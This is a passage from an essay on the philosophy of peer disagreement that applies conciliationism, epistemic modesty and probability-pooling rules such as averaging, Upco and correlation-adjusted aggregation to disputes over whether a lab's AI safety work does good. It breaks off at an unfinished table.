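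Those reasons may be weaker than they seem. Suppose the employee is 80 percent sure of being right on each question. If the questions are independent, the employee has a 51.2 percent chance of being right on all three and the critic has a 0.8 percent chance, so the odds are 64 to 1 in the employee's favor. But the answers may not be independent. Someone who becomes convinced that alignment is very hard will tend to value delay more, and may then worry more about racing and look harder for signs that there is still time. If one underlying judgment produced all three answers, the employee and the critic have disagreed only once, and the odds are 4 to 1. Even that figure assumes that the employee is justified in staying 80 percent sure when the critic disagrees with the underlying judgment.

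Many philosophers think Elga's argument excuses partisans too easily. *Conciliationism and Moral Spinelessness* (2016) presents the conciliationist with a dilemma. If the dispute is only about abortion, Ann may use all her other controversial opinions against Beth, which "threatens to license objectionable dogmatism". The more unusual Ann's opinions are, the more mistakes she will find in everyone else, and the less she will have to listen. She could even take Beth's disagreement as a sign that her own view is right. If the dispute instead covers the whole cluster of allied issues, Ann must set her opinions on those issues aside, but she and Beth still share a great many moral beliefs, which give her good reason to trust Beth's judgment.

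*The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* also stresses this shared background. People who disagree about abortion agree that slavery is wrong, and disputes about the moral status of animals often arise between people who share nearly all their other views. An employee and a critic of the same lab typically agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that competition tempts companies to cut corners, claims that plenty of people outside the field would dispute. Opinions within the field also don't always divide into two camps. Carlsmith judged Anthropic net positive even though he thinks he is more worried about misaligned AI than its typical employee.

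Sherman objects to a different step. If Ann can't assess Beth's reliability, it doesn't follow that Beth's judgment is worse than her own. Sherman thinks Ann should try to explain what led Beth astray and why it didn't mislead Ann too. If she can't, she knows that one of them is badly mistaken but has no grounds for thinking it is Beth.

These replies don't show that allied disagreements are irrelevant. Vavova compares three people who disagree with you about abortion. One agrees with you on every other moral question, one is your political opposite, and one is a homicidal sociopath who rejects all your moral views. The first should trouble you most, because your shared views give you the most grounds for judging that person reliable. By the same reasoning, a lab employee should be most troubled by a critic who accepts the employee's timelines and estimate of how hard alignment is but still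 thinks the lab does harm.

### When nobody can tell who is better placed

The researcher may go through all of this and still not know which of the two is more reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls these unknown cases. Its example is a neighbor who disagrees with you about whether property taxes will rise next year. If you have no idea how much the neighbor knows about local politics, you have no basis for calling them your superior, inferior or peer.

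The encyclopedia suggests that when you can't tell which party to a dispute is more reliable, the right response is probably the same as if they were peers, because you have no more reason to favor either one. It compares reliability with weight. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but if you have to choose the lighter one to cross a weak bridge and can't tell who that is, you have no more reason to choose either than if their weights were equal.

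Nathan King reaches a similar conclusion because strict peers are rare. Real inquirers hardly ever have identical evidence and equal skill in judging it, or good reason to think they do. According to *Elgin’s Community-Oriented Steadfastness*, King therefore proposes that philosophers consider a broader principle, which requires people to become less confident when someone disagrees with them and they have no reason to think themselves better placed. Under this principle, the researcher can't dismiss the colleague just because nobody has proved them equals, and would need a positive reason to claim an advantage. Sherman likewise suggests that presuming people are peers, unless there is evidence against it, is at least as plausible as feeling free to ignore people one can't assess.

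Vavova disagrees. She imagines a dispute with a stranger over whether an ice jam caused a leak in her office ceiling. She knows only that the stranger is human and disagrees with her. She has lived in old Massachusetts houses and seen such leaks, but the stranger could be a Californian who has never seen snow or someone from Wisconsin with more experience than she has. She can't compare the stranger's reliability with her own, so she says conciliationism "remains silent" in this case. She doesn't conclude that she is the better judge.

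The two sides may have different kinds of ignorance in mind. In Vavova's case, she knows a good deal about herself and almost nothing about the other person, like a lab employee who disagrees with an anonymous voter in an online poll. The researcher and the colleague know each other's work well but lack a way to weigh one person's advantages against the other's. The comparison with weight fits this second case better, and on King's principle both people should become less confident, though the principle doesn't specify by how much.

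### Whether the disagreement is deep

Philosophers call a disagreement deep when it extends to standards of evidence. Once you set aside everything in dispute, you have almost nothing left by which to judge the other person, and so at best a very weak reason to count them as a peer. Vavova imagines someone who thinks the world will end tomorrow because a fortune-teller read it in tea leaves. You disagree with this person about the prediction and about what would count as evidence for it. Someone who rejects induction, the practice of learning from past cases what to expect in new ones, differs from you even more fundamentally.

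Deep disputes can also be about who the experts are. Young-earth creationists trust their pastors on the age of the earth and may hold that God planted the fossils to mislead people, so no fossil could settle which side has the real experts. *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* uses the case, which comes from Jason Decker and Daniel Groll, against the idea that a divided group can know nothing until it has an independent way to identify the experts. If that were right, biologists wouldn't know that the earth is millions of years old. (A similar difficulty arises when critics say that a whole field of supposed experts is worthless.)

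People in a deep disagreement can rarely name a fact that would change their minds and that their opponents would accept as relevant. In most of the dispute over AI safety work, people can name such facts. Employees and critics both care whether a test result delayed a release, where investors' money would otherwise have gone, and how rivals responded to a new model. Remmelt's crux, whistleblowing by employees, is another such fact.

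The dispute comes closest to a deep disagreement over how much people can learn from present-day models about much more powerful ones. To a researcher who treats alignment as an engineering problem, years of successful experiments are strong evidence that the work helps. Someone who expects a superintelligent system to defeat any method that worked on weaker ones may think the same experiments show almost nothing, and may rely on theoretical arguments that the first researcher finds too speculative to count. They can't use the experiments to settle which of them is the better judge, because they disagree about what the experiments are evidence of. This matters a great deal to a verdict on the whole field, but much less to whether one person's testing job does good over the next few years, since the researcher and the colleague can look at the same releases, delays and copied policies and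 agree on what they mean.

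## The case for moving toward the other side

If the researcher counts the colleague as a peer, the next question is how far to move from 0.75. The most discussed answer is the Equal Weight View, on which a peer's opinion counts for as much as one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a combination of three claims:

1. Defeat: learning that a peer disagrees with you gives you a reason to believe that you are mistaken.
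2. Equal Weight: this reason is just as strong as the reason your own opinion gives you to believe that you are right.
3. Independence: your reasons for discounting the peer's opinion must be independent of the disagreement itself.

### A restaurant bill and two thermometers

In *Disagreement as Evidence*, the philosopher David Christensen describes two friends who have eaten out together for years. They always tip 20 percent, split the bill and do the sum in their heads. When their answers differ, they check with a calculator, and the two have been right equally often. Tonight one friend gets $43 and the other gets $45. Neither has had more wine or seems more tired. Christensen thinks the first friend should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43.

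The first friend loses confidence, which fits Defeat, and ends up equally confident in the two answers, which fits Equal Weight. Independence rules out the reply, "She's usually as good at this as I am, but our shares are $43, so tonight she must have slipped," because it assumes the answer in dispute. The first friend could fairly reply that the other friend had drunk more or hadn't double-checked, because one can know these things without relying on the disputed sum.

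The thermometer case makes the same point with an example in which neither person has any reasoning to defend. Two people in a room have equally reliable thermometers, one reading 72 and the other 75. It would be irrational for the person with the 72 reading to keep believing it just because it came from their own thermometer, or to decide that the other thermometer is broken because it reads differently. Conciliationists think people are like thermometers in the relevant way, since they take in evidence and form opinions with some degree of reliability. Defenders of steadfastness reply that nobody can treat their own judgment as just one more instrument.

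Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) argues for Equal Weight by asking what would happen if people gave their own opinions a little extra weight. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races without being told who won, and you start out thinking that you are equally good at it. If you could be 70 percent confident of being right each time you disagreed, then after 100 disagreements you would expect to have been right in about 70 of them. You could conclude from the disagreements alone that you were much the better judge. Elga thinks this would be absurd even if you really had judged the races better.

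Elga's argument is especially strong for AI safety because no one yet knows how the efforts will turn out. A researcher who slightly favors their own side in every dispute with a colleague could build up an impressive record of being right, with only their own verdicts as evidence.

In the opening case, the colleague's 0.25 is evidence that one of them has misread what they both know. The researcher can't name any advantage that makes the colleague more likely to have made the mistake. The researcher also can't argue that the tests obviously do good and the colleague must therefore have missed something. It would be fair to point out that the colleague had skimmed the papers on a night flight, if that were true. Without a reason of that kind, both should move to 0.5.

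All this assumes that the two really are peers, and they have nothing like the friends' years of calculator checks to show it.

### Splitting the difference

The Equal Weight View leaves both peers at even odds only when their opinions balance around 0.5, as 0.75 and 0.25 do. If the researcher had started at 0.9 and the colleague at 0.4, they would still have disagreed at first about whether the work probably helps. But splitting the difference would move both to (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65, so both would then think that it does, at odds of a little under two to one.

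The same applies to groups. Suppose ten peers have judged a lab separately, and seven put the chance that it is net positive at 0.7 while three put it at 0.2. The average is (7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.2)/10 = 0.55. This is still on the majority's side of 0.5, but only slightly, because each critic is further below 0.5 than each supporter is above it. To move to the average, each of the seven would lower their estimate by 0.15 and each of the three would raise theirs by 0.35.

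It is also easy to average the answers by mistake, instead of the confidence in each. The friends in the restaurant should divide their confidence between $43 and $45 rather than conclude that they owe $44, which both of them may have good reason to rule out. Likewise, a researcher who moves to 0.5 has become less sure whether the work does good or harm, but can still think that it might do a great deal of either.

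Averaging can't be exactly right, even as a rule for credences. Christensen imagines a doctor who is 0.97 confident that a dose is correct and asks an equally qualified colleague for an independent opinion. The colleague is 0.96 confident. Averaging would slightly lower the first doctor's confidence, but it should rise, because a second expert separately reached nearly the same view. Elga also denies that the Equal Weight View is a policy of simple averaging. Other formulas handle agreement better and don't depend on the order in which one hears from people, but the average is a reasonable first estimate for two peers on opposite sides of 0.5.

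Elga (2010) argues in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* that conciliation does not favor whoever refuses to budge. If the colleague stayed at 0.25 and the researcher split the difference again at every meeting, the researcher would go from 0.75 to 0.5, then to 0.375 and 0.3125, and end up almost adopting the colleague's view. On Elga's account, only the first step is justified. An opinion should move you only as far as it is independent of those you have already taken into account, and you learn nothing new when someone you know to be stubborn repeats themselves. So a critic who makes the same case every month for a year should count as one opinion, as should a lab employee who keeps giving the same defense.

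### Lewis's defense of modesty

A version of this argument has been familiar for years within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and includes many AI safety researchers. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that on almost any question, you should give your own conviction no more weight than the opinion of any one of your peers.

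In Lewis's main example, Adam and Beatrice are peers who have argued at length over whether a tree is an oak. Adam's credence that it is an oak is 0.8, and Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver knows nothing about the tree, but he knows both figures and knows that the two are equally good judges. He has no reason to favor either, so he should settle on about 0.6. Over thousands of such trees, Oliver would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by always siding with Adam. Lewis thinks Adam should move to 0.6 as well, because Adam knows everything that Oliver knows about who is reliable, and the right credence shouldn't depend on which person one is.

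Lewis adds that the benefit grows with numbers. If people's guesses are centered on the truth and their errors are independent, the average of 10 guesses has about a third of the typical error of a single guess, and the average of 100 has a tenth. The benefit shrinks when people haven't judged separately, since averaging the guesses of a hundred people who read the same few essays won't remove a mistake they all took from those essays.

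He criticizes people who exempt themselves because they have spotted a bias in the other side. He thinks the question to ask is "How are you better?" A critic may be right that salaries sway lab employees, but the employees also know things the critic doesn't, so the critic needs a reason to think the bias outweighs that knowledge. An employee who thinks critics are attached to their reputations has to answer the same question.

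Strong modesty has a drawback that Lewis acknowledges. If everyone reports the opinion they reached after deferring to others, later listeners will count some people's judgments more than once. Suppose Beatrice moves from 0.4 to 0.6 out of respect for Adam, who stays at 0.8. Charlie, whose own estimate is 0.4, then averages all three figures and gets 0.6, although the three original judgments average about 0.53. Lewis's remedy is for people to keep two credences. One, "by my lights", comes from their own reading of the evidence, and the other, "all things considered", also includes what their peers think. The researcher could then say, "By my lights it's 0.75, but all things considered I'm at 0.5." The first figure is more useful to publish, because other people can combine it with their own.

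Claire Zabel, commenting on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, called this point essential and observed that hardly anyone outside the movement draws the distinction. This may also explain why modesty has a bad reputation among people who value original research. A person can keep developing an unpopular argument and publish it while accepting that it is probably wrong. Lewis thinks a community needs people to do this, since nobody would discover anything if everyone only deferred.

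Lewis's advice is harder to apply when it isn't clear who the experts are. In his example, someone in the early 1940s wants to know whether there will soon be explosives vastly more powerful than existing ones. Experts on explosives would have said no, but the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Similarly, it isn't clear whether to ask alignment researchers, the engineers who build the models, economists who study competition between firms, or historians of arms control about the value of AI safety work. Lewis thinks one can sometimes make progress by seeing whether members of one group change their minds after talking to another. If a field is so divided that even its best judges don't tend toward an answer, he recommends having little confidence in any answer.

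### Skepticism about every controversial question

Many philosophers dislike conciliation because of that recommendation. Informed people disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, how hard alignment is, whether pausing would help and whether a given lab does good. If researchers move toward the middle in every dispute, they may have no firm opinions left on anything that matters to their job. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness.

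Elga answers with his argument from allied disputes, which implies that many opponents don't have to move toward the other side's view. But he doesn't claim that this is true of everyone, and he accepts that his view requires far more deference than most people show. He says that this "is no embarrassment to the view". If people are too sure of themselves about hard questions, a theory that justified their confidence would be worse than his.

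Steadfast views can also face the skeptical threat, not just the Equal Weight View. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, most steadfast views give a person some reason to favor their own side against one peer, such as trust in their own faculties or evidence they can't put into words. Such a reason might justify holding out against a single colleague, but it is much less convincing against hundreds, and on many controversial questions every position is held by a minority.

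Disagreement threatens some beliefs more than others. According to the encyclopedia, the most exposed are those that a great many very able people have investigated for a very long time, under the best conditions, without reaching any significant agreement. Beliefs about free will are a clear example. The effect of AI safety work fits this description only in part. Few people have studied it in depth, the industry changes every few months, and much of the evidence is inside companies. This gives the researcher some hope that new evidence will settle parts of the dispute. It doesn't justify confidence now, because the same conditions make both the researcher's and the colleague's judgment less reliable.

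Christensen raises a more extreme version of the worry. Suppose someone sincerely rejects nearly all your beliefs, including your belief that you can think straight. Under Independence, you can't use any of those beliefs to dismiss this person's views, so you seem to have no choice but to conciliate about everything. Christensen suggests that you should conciliate only to the extent that, after setting the disputed reasoning aside, you still have strong positive reason to think the other person likely to be right. You have no such reason when a crank disputes everything. The researcher can't use this reply to dismiss the colleague, though, because the colleague's careful work on other problems is a positive reason to trust them.

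### What becomes of the original evidence

Suppose their shared evidence supports 0.75, so the researcher read it correctly and the colleague didn't. Splitting the difference still moves both to 0.5, and would do so whatever the evidence supported, because the calculation uses only their two opinions. Thomas Kelly, who built several counterexamples to the Equal Weight View on this point, objects that the view ignores the evidence.

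Lewis answers that the average already reflects the evidence. Adam's 0.8 is a summary of everything he noticed about the tree, and Beatrice's 0.4 is a summary of what she noticed. If Adam averages the two figures and then raises the result because the leaves look so much like oak leaves, he has counted the leaves twice.

This explains why Adam shouldn't add his evidence again, but it doesn't tell us what to say if Adam summarized the evidence well and Beatrice summarized it badly. Christensen concedes part of the objection. He says conciliation is only a response to the news that a peer disagrees, and it doesn't repair an earlier misreading. So the colleague's new 0.5 is still not fully rational, and the colleague has more reason to revise than the researcher does.

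Some defenders of the Equal Weight View concede less. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a logician who believes a new proof works and shows it to a capable colleague, who agrees, though both have missed a subtle error. It still seems rational for the logician to be confident, because a competent checker's approval is evidence even when it is misleading.

Kelly is right that two people can average their way to a figure the evidence doesn't support. But his point is hard for the researcher to use, because misreading the evidence usually feels the same as reading it well. The researcher can't defend staying at 0.75 by saying it is correct without relying on the reasoning in dispute. The researcher can, however, go back to the evidence and check, for instance, whether a test result ever did delay a release. Conciliation applies to the disagreement that remains after such checks.

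### Disagreement about disagreement

Philosophers disagree about the Equal Weight View itself. When Christensen wrote *Disagreement as Evidence*, he thought excellent philosophers were split roughly evenly on conciliationism (the general name for conciliatory views). By his own standard, he shouldn't be highly confident that conciliationism is true.

Elga argues in a 2010 paper that the problem is more basic, because a method that recommends a rival method gives inconsistent advice. In his analogy, *Consumer Reports* recommends buying only toaster X, but also recommends trusting *Smart Shopper* instead, whose only recommended toaster is Y. Readers can't do both. Similarly, a researcher who conciliates about everything should lower their confidence in the testing work from 0.75 to 0.5, but should also give weight to peers who think that staying at 0.75 is fine. Elga concludes that a conciliatory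 view with no exceptions is incoherent.

Elga then defends conciliating about the weather, politics and most other things, but not about how to respond to disagreement. This exception looks like special pleading, but he replies that any fundamental method must make it for itself if its advice is to be consistent. A magazine that ranks itself first every year isn't bending its standards, since its editors couldn't consistently recommend toaster X while calling a magazine that recommends toaster Y the better guide. Lewis adopts much the same exception for modesty and admits that it is inelegant.

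Some philosophers still find the exception arbitrary. Blessenohl (2015), in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, points out that Elga explains why a method must stand firm about itself, but not why one should conciliate about everything else. The usual explanation is that a peer's dissent is evidence of a mistake. This applies equally when the peer is a philosopher who rejects conciliationism, so combining it with Elga's argument leads to a contradiction.

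John Pittard has tried to show that the exception follows from respect for one's peers. As Blessenohl presents the argument, Alice accepts conciliationism and meets Bob, a peer who rejects it. If she becomes less confident in it because Bob disagrees, she defers to his conclusion but uses conciliatory reasoning, which he thinks is mistaken. If she stays confident, she avoids that reasoning but doesn't defer to his conclusion. She goes against Bob either way, so respect for him gives her no reason to prefer lowering her confidence. This conflict doesn't arise in an ordinary dispute, such as the one over the restaurant bill.

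Blessenohl has two objections to Pittard's argument. First, people conciliate because dissent is evidence of error, and that reason doesn't support giving Bob's view of Alice's reasoning the same importance as his view of her conclusion. Second, even if it did, the argument would work only against someone who rejects conciliationism outright. If Bob merely had some doubts about it, Alice would again have reason to lower her confidence. The first objection seems stronger, since most of the restaurant case's appeal comes from the thought that the friend's answer is evidence.

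Christensen doubts that self-defeat is as damaging to conciliationism as it looks. He compares conciliationism with a principle he calls Minimal Humility, which applies when you have thought casually about a claim for ten minutes and decided it is true. You then learn that many people, most of them smarter and better informed than you, have thought about it long and hard and have independently and unanimously decided it is false. Under this principle, you should become less confident. Hardly anyone would deny this, yet if such a group rejected Minimal Humility, someone who had accepted it after ten minutes' casual thought would have to doubt it. If that possibility doesn't show that Minimal Humility is false, the same possibility doesn't show that conciliationism is false either.

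Christensen admits that the comparison has a limit. Experts haven't rejected Minimal Humility, so people can remain confident of it, but many have rejected conciliationism. The argument therefore defends the truth of conciliationism but doesn't justify being sure of it.

Dixon argues in *No Hope for Conciliationism* that philosophers should abandon the view because it almost certainly undermines itself. Gausselin, in *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem*, raises a similar problem that most existing replies don't solve, and which the Stanford Encyclopedia connects with disagreements over who counts as a peer. On the other side, Weintraub defends one of the existing replies in *Who’s Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?* and argues that, given this reply, the Equal Weight View calls for less suspension of judgment than people assume. *More hope for conciliationism* also defends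 conciliation, but acknowledges that the view has been received mostly negatively.

A researcher who is unsure about conciliation still has some reason to move. Suppose they think the Equal Weight View, which would put their credence at 0.5, is as likely to be right as a steadfast view that would leave it at 0.75. Averaging the two gives 0.625. This is only a rough compromise, and a committed steadfast philosopher would object that averaging rival theories is already conciliatory. Christensen also notes that someone who becomes less sure of conciliationism because others reject it may later decide that, by their new and more steadfast standard, they gave up too much.

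## Formulas for combining probabilities

The researcher at 0.75 and the colleague at 0.25 both end up at 0.5 under all the usual formulas, because their probabilities are equally far from 0.5 on opposite sides. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, think that relying on such symmetrical examples has misled philosophers into equating equal weight with averaging. When the probabilities aren't symmetrical or more people are involved, the formulas can give different results, even about whether the work probably helps.

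### Another person's credence as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, treats the colleague's statement like any other evidence. In its odds form, the researcher multiplies the old odds by a fraction:

new odds = old odds × (chance the colleague would say 0.25 if the work helps) / (chance the colleague would say 0.25 if it harms)

The researcher starts at odds of 3 to 1. If the colleague is three times as likely to say 0.25 about harmful work as about helpful work, the fraction is 1/3 and the new odds are even. If the colleague is only 1.5 times as likely to say it, the new odds are 2 to 1, a credence of 0.67. If the colleague is a habitual pessimist who would say 0.25 about almost anything, the fraction is close to 1 and the researcher should barely change the odds. Some people are wrong so reliably that their pessimism should raise the researcher's credence.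 Easwaran and colleagues call them anti-experts and suggest that most of us know of a political pundit or film critic like this.

So an opinion's strength as evidence depends on how well it tracks the truth. Under Independence, the researcher must also estimate the fraction without assuming that the work helps.

Easwaran and colleagues regard this as the correct standard but doubt that people can meet it. Someone with opinions on two claims who meets two peers, each giving probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth, would need to assign probabilities to more than 300,000 combinations. People also rarely have prior expectations about what someone they have just met will say. These difficulties have led to interest in shortcuts.

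### Three shortcuts

Suppose a researcher at 0.8 talks to two colleagues, one at 0.6 and one at 0.2. Their odds are 4, 1.5 and 0.25.

Linear averaging, the ordinary kind used so far for splitting the difference, gives (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2)/3 = 0.533.

The geometric mean of odds is the nth root of the product of n people's odds. Here the product is 1.5, and its cube root gives odds of 1.145, or a probability of 0.534.

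Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", multiplies the odds without taking a root. For two people with credences *p* and *q*, the formula is *pq*/(*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)). It gives the same answer as Bayes' rule if each colleague's odds equal the likelihood ratio for their stated credence, so that someone who says 0.2 is four times as likely to say it when the work harms as when it helps. In the example, credences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 give odds of 4, 1.5 and 0.25, whose product is 1.5, a probability of 0.6. The opinions at 0.8 and 0.2 cancel, and adding a colleague at 0.5 would not change the result.

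The two averages nearly coincide here, but they differ more when someone is close to certain. If two people are at 0.75 and a critic is at 0.01, linear averaging gives 0.50, the geometric mean of odds gives 0.31 and Upco gives 0.08. Moving the critic from 0.1 to 0.01 changes the linear average by only 0.03, but it changes the critic's odds from 9 to 1 against to 99 to 1 against, which strongly affects the rules that use odds. That effect is appropriate if the critic has very strong evidence, but linear averaging distorts the result less if 0.01 is just the critic's emphatic way of talking.

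The result of linear averaging also depends on the order of conversations if the researcher splits the difference with each person in turn. A researcher who starts at 0.8 moves to 0.7 after meeting the colleague at 0.6, and then to 0.45 after meeting the colleague at 0.2. In the reverse order, the researcher moves to 0.5 and then to 0.55, so the order decides whether the researcher ends up thinking the work probably helps. The order matters because the last person gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest. Taking the geometric mean of the odds one person at a time has the same flaw, and gives 0.44 in the first order and 0.55 in the second.

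The researcher can fix this by averaging everyone's original credences again after each conversation, but must then keep track of how many people have already influenced each opinion. Upco doesn't require this record, because the order of multiplication doesn't change the product.

A different problem is that when everyone hears the same news, some formulas give different results depending on whether people combine their probabilities before or after hearing it. Suppose one person puts the probability that the work helps at 0.8 and another puts it at 0.2. Both then learn that a test result delayed a dangerous release, which they consider three times as likely if the work helps as if it doesn't. If they take the linear average first, they get 0.5, which the news raises to 0.75. If they hear the news first, they move to 0.92 and 0.43, and the linear average is 0.68. The geometric mean of odds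 gives 0.75 either way. Upco gives 0.75 if they combine before the news but 0.9 if they combine after it, because it then counts the same news twice.

Upco's result also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose two people each give 0.4 to the work helping, 0.3 to its harming and 0.3 to its making no real difference. If they apply Upco to all three possibilities, their credence that it helps rises to 0.47. If they first combine the other two as "doesn't help", it falls to 0.31. This is because Upco lowers a shared credence below 0.5 when there are two possibilities, but when there are three and the other two are equally likely, it lowers only a credence below a third. People who use Upco on AI safety therefore need to agree beforehand whether "no real difference" is a separate answer.

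### When agreement should raise confidence

If two people both have a credence of 0.7, either kind of averaging leaves them at 0.7. Under Upco, they multiply odds of 7 to 3 by odds of 7 to 3, which gives a credence of 0.845. Easwaran and colleagues use the term "synergy" for cases like this, where the combined credence is more extreme than anyone's original one. In Christensen's case of the two doctors at 0.97 and 0.96, Upco gives more than 0.998.

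Synergy is right when people have separate evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, give the example of someone whose polling data make them 70 percent confident that most voters favor a party, and who then meets a rational person who is 80 percent confident. If the second person has seen the same polls plus some more, the first should move to 80 percent. If the second person has seen entirely different polls, the first should go above 80 percent, because together they have more data in the party's favor than either had alone.

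They also show how Upco combines different people's evidence. Two friends want to know how biased a coin is. Each tosses it 20 times in private, and one gets 5 heads while the other gets 15. If both started by treating every possible bias as equally likely, multiplying their opinions about the bias, as Upco does, gives exactly the opinion they would have formed from all 40 tosses, 20 of which were heads. Linear averaging gives a curve with two humps, as if the coin were probably biased one way or the other, although the combined tosses suggest that it is close to fair.

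For this to work, the two sets of evidence must be independent once the truth of the matter is fixed. If the coin's bias is known, one friend's tosses give no information about the other's. The friends must also have started from an even spread of credence, or else know where they started. If they had the same starting point, they can multiply their present odds and divide by the starting odds, so that the starting odds count only once. Suppose two people at AI companies both began at 0.6 because of the same general arguments, and separate experiences then moved each to 0.7. Dividing by the starting odds of 1.5 gives a probability of 0.78, instead of the 0.845 they would get without dividing. If they had both begun at 0.7 and learned nothing since, the same calculation would correctly leave them at 0.7.

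Pettigrew and Weisberg also describe a problem with averaging two experts' credences. An official might plan to adopt either expert's credence if she hears only that one, and to average the two if they differ. These plans are consistent only if the official is certain that the experts will never differ. Upco avoids this problem, again after dividing out a shared starting point.

Upco can also lead to double counting, which Lewis's "by my lights" credences are meant to prevent. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, you are at 0.8 and two peers are each at 0.6. Combining all three by Upco gives 0.9. But if the two peers have already talked and moved to 0.69 each, multiplying in both of their new figures gives 0.95, the same result as combining your 0.8 with four separate people at 0.6.

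The researcher and the colleague have read the same papers, so they may have no separate evidence. Their agreement could still be informative, because each person's reading is a check on the other's. Easwaran and colleagues discuss two weather forecasters who share all their data and both put the chance of rain at 0.55. Each is 75 percent sure that the data support 0.6 and 25 percent sure that they support 0.4. When they learn that they agree, they should become 90 percent sure that the data support 0.6. Their credence in rain then rises to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Agreement from more forecasters should never raise it above 0.6, whereas multiplying their credences in rain would eventually bring it close to certainty. Similarly, if the published evidence supports a credence of at most 0.7 that AI safety work is net positive, agreement among a hundred careful readers can't justify 0.9.

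### Opinions from shared sources

Most opinions fall between fully separate and fully shared. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. For *n* equally reliable people, the smaller number is

effective number = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 if one person's mistakes tell you nothing about another's, and 1 if everyone makes the same mistakes.

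The formula comes from comparing two averages. If each person's error has variance *s*² (a measure of how widely the errors spread), the average of *n* correlated estimates has an error variance of *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent estimates has an error variance of *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number.

At a correlation of 0.3, twenty opinions count as about three independent ones (20/6.7). Forty count as 3.15, and the total can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however many people are consulted. After the first few people, consulting someone who learned about the subject elsewhere helps far more than consulting another person like them.

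Kahn (2012) derived a version for probabilities in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*. For *n* people whose errors have correlation *r*, the formula raises each person's odds to the power 1/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) and multiplies the results, assuming that everyone started from even odds. With a correlation of 0 this is Upco, and with a correlation of 1 it is the geometric mean of odds. For the three people at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, a correlation of 0.3 gives 0.56, between the geometric mean's 0.534 and Upco's 0.6. In one of Kahn's examples, slightly overconfident experts at 70 and 80 percent yield 76 percent if their errors are almost perfectly correlated and 88 percent if they are independent.

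Kahn also tested several rules on simulated groups of up to ten experts. A rule that assumed independence did as well as any when the experts were independent, but its scores dropped steeply as the correlation and the number of experts rose. Simple averaging did badly at low correlations but matched the full model once the correlation reached 0.5.

These formulas assume that everyone is equally reliable and that every pair of people has the same correlation. The second assumption fails if a few people taught all the rest. Kahn's version also assumes that the experts' log-odds (the logarithms of their odds) follow a bell curve, which is the case Clemen and Winkler examined most closely. Most importantly, the correlation must be between people's errors, because two good judges will often agree simply by both being right, and such agreement is no reason to discount them.

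Researchers can measure correlated errors when they know the right answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, mainly on whether one followed from the other, and compared their answers with the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for nine independent judges of the same quality. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for 21 AI judges, which were worth 2.6 independent ones. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 across families.

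Human experts' judgments can be closely correlated too. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling. These figures can't go directly into the formula, because some of the correlation may come from experts tracking the same truth. But the causes Broomell and Budescu list, including shared data, similar training and open discussion, all exist in AI safety. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community that spreads its ideas through online forums, career programs and policy advocacy, and many of its members have read the same essays.

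Twenty safety researchers who learned the case for their work from those essays might therefore count as three independent opinions. The same discount applies to critics. Six critics who all read the same few posts about safety-washing would count as 2.4 at a correlation of 0.3, or 1.7 at 0.5. Discounting only one's opponents would be unfair without evidence that the two groups formed their opinions differently.

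### Combining the evidence itself

All these rules start from people's credences and rely on assumptions about the evidence behind them. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) proposes an evidence-first method, which combines the evidence and then works out a single credence from it. In the paper's example, Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and Beatrice has seen 3 in 10. Both put the chance of heads at 0.3, so any average is 0.3, but these credences don't show that Ahmed has ten times as much evidence. If the next ten tosses all came up heads, his observed share of heads would rise only to 0.36, while hers would rise to 0.65.

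The method also avoids counting shared evidence twice. Suppose one employee has followed ten model releases and saw tests change the company's plans in eight, while another followed ten and saw this happen in five. They had five releases in common, and the plans changed in four of those. Adding their records would give 13 out of 20, or 65 percent. Counting the shared releases only once gives 9 out of 15, or 60 percent.

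Babic and colleagues show that Upco is a special case of their method, for people with independent evidence and an even starting point. When nobody knows what evidence the credences are based on, the method can't give an answer, though it can help people judge which combinations are reasonable. The method is also easier to apply to something countable, such as how often tests change a release, than to whether AI safety work is net positive. Two people can pool their release records and still disagree about how valuable a changed release is.

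### Choosing a rule for disputes over AI safety

Averaging suits people who have read the same papers and seen the same results, because they have little separate evidence to add up. With the geometric mean of odds, they get the same answer whether they combine their views before or after learning shared news. Linear averaging is safer if someone is nearly certain mostly because of temperament. Upco is better for combining the views of a lab employee who has watched how executives use test results and an outsider who has studied how rival companies react, provided that they divide out their shared starting probability. People who can list their evidence should compare the lists before using any formula.

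For a larger group, the assumed correlation can matter more than anything else. Suppose twenty safety researchers put the chance that a lab does good at 0.7, and six critics put it at 0.2. The linear average is 0.58. Kahn's rule gives very different answers depending on how the 26 people formed their opinions:

| Assumption | Combined credence |
|---|---|
| All 26 judged independently | more than 0.999 |
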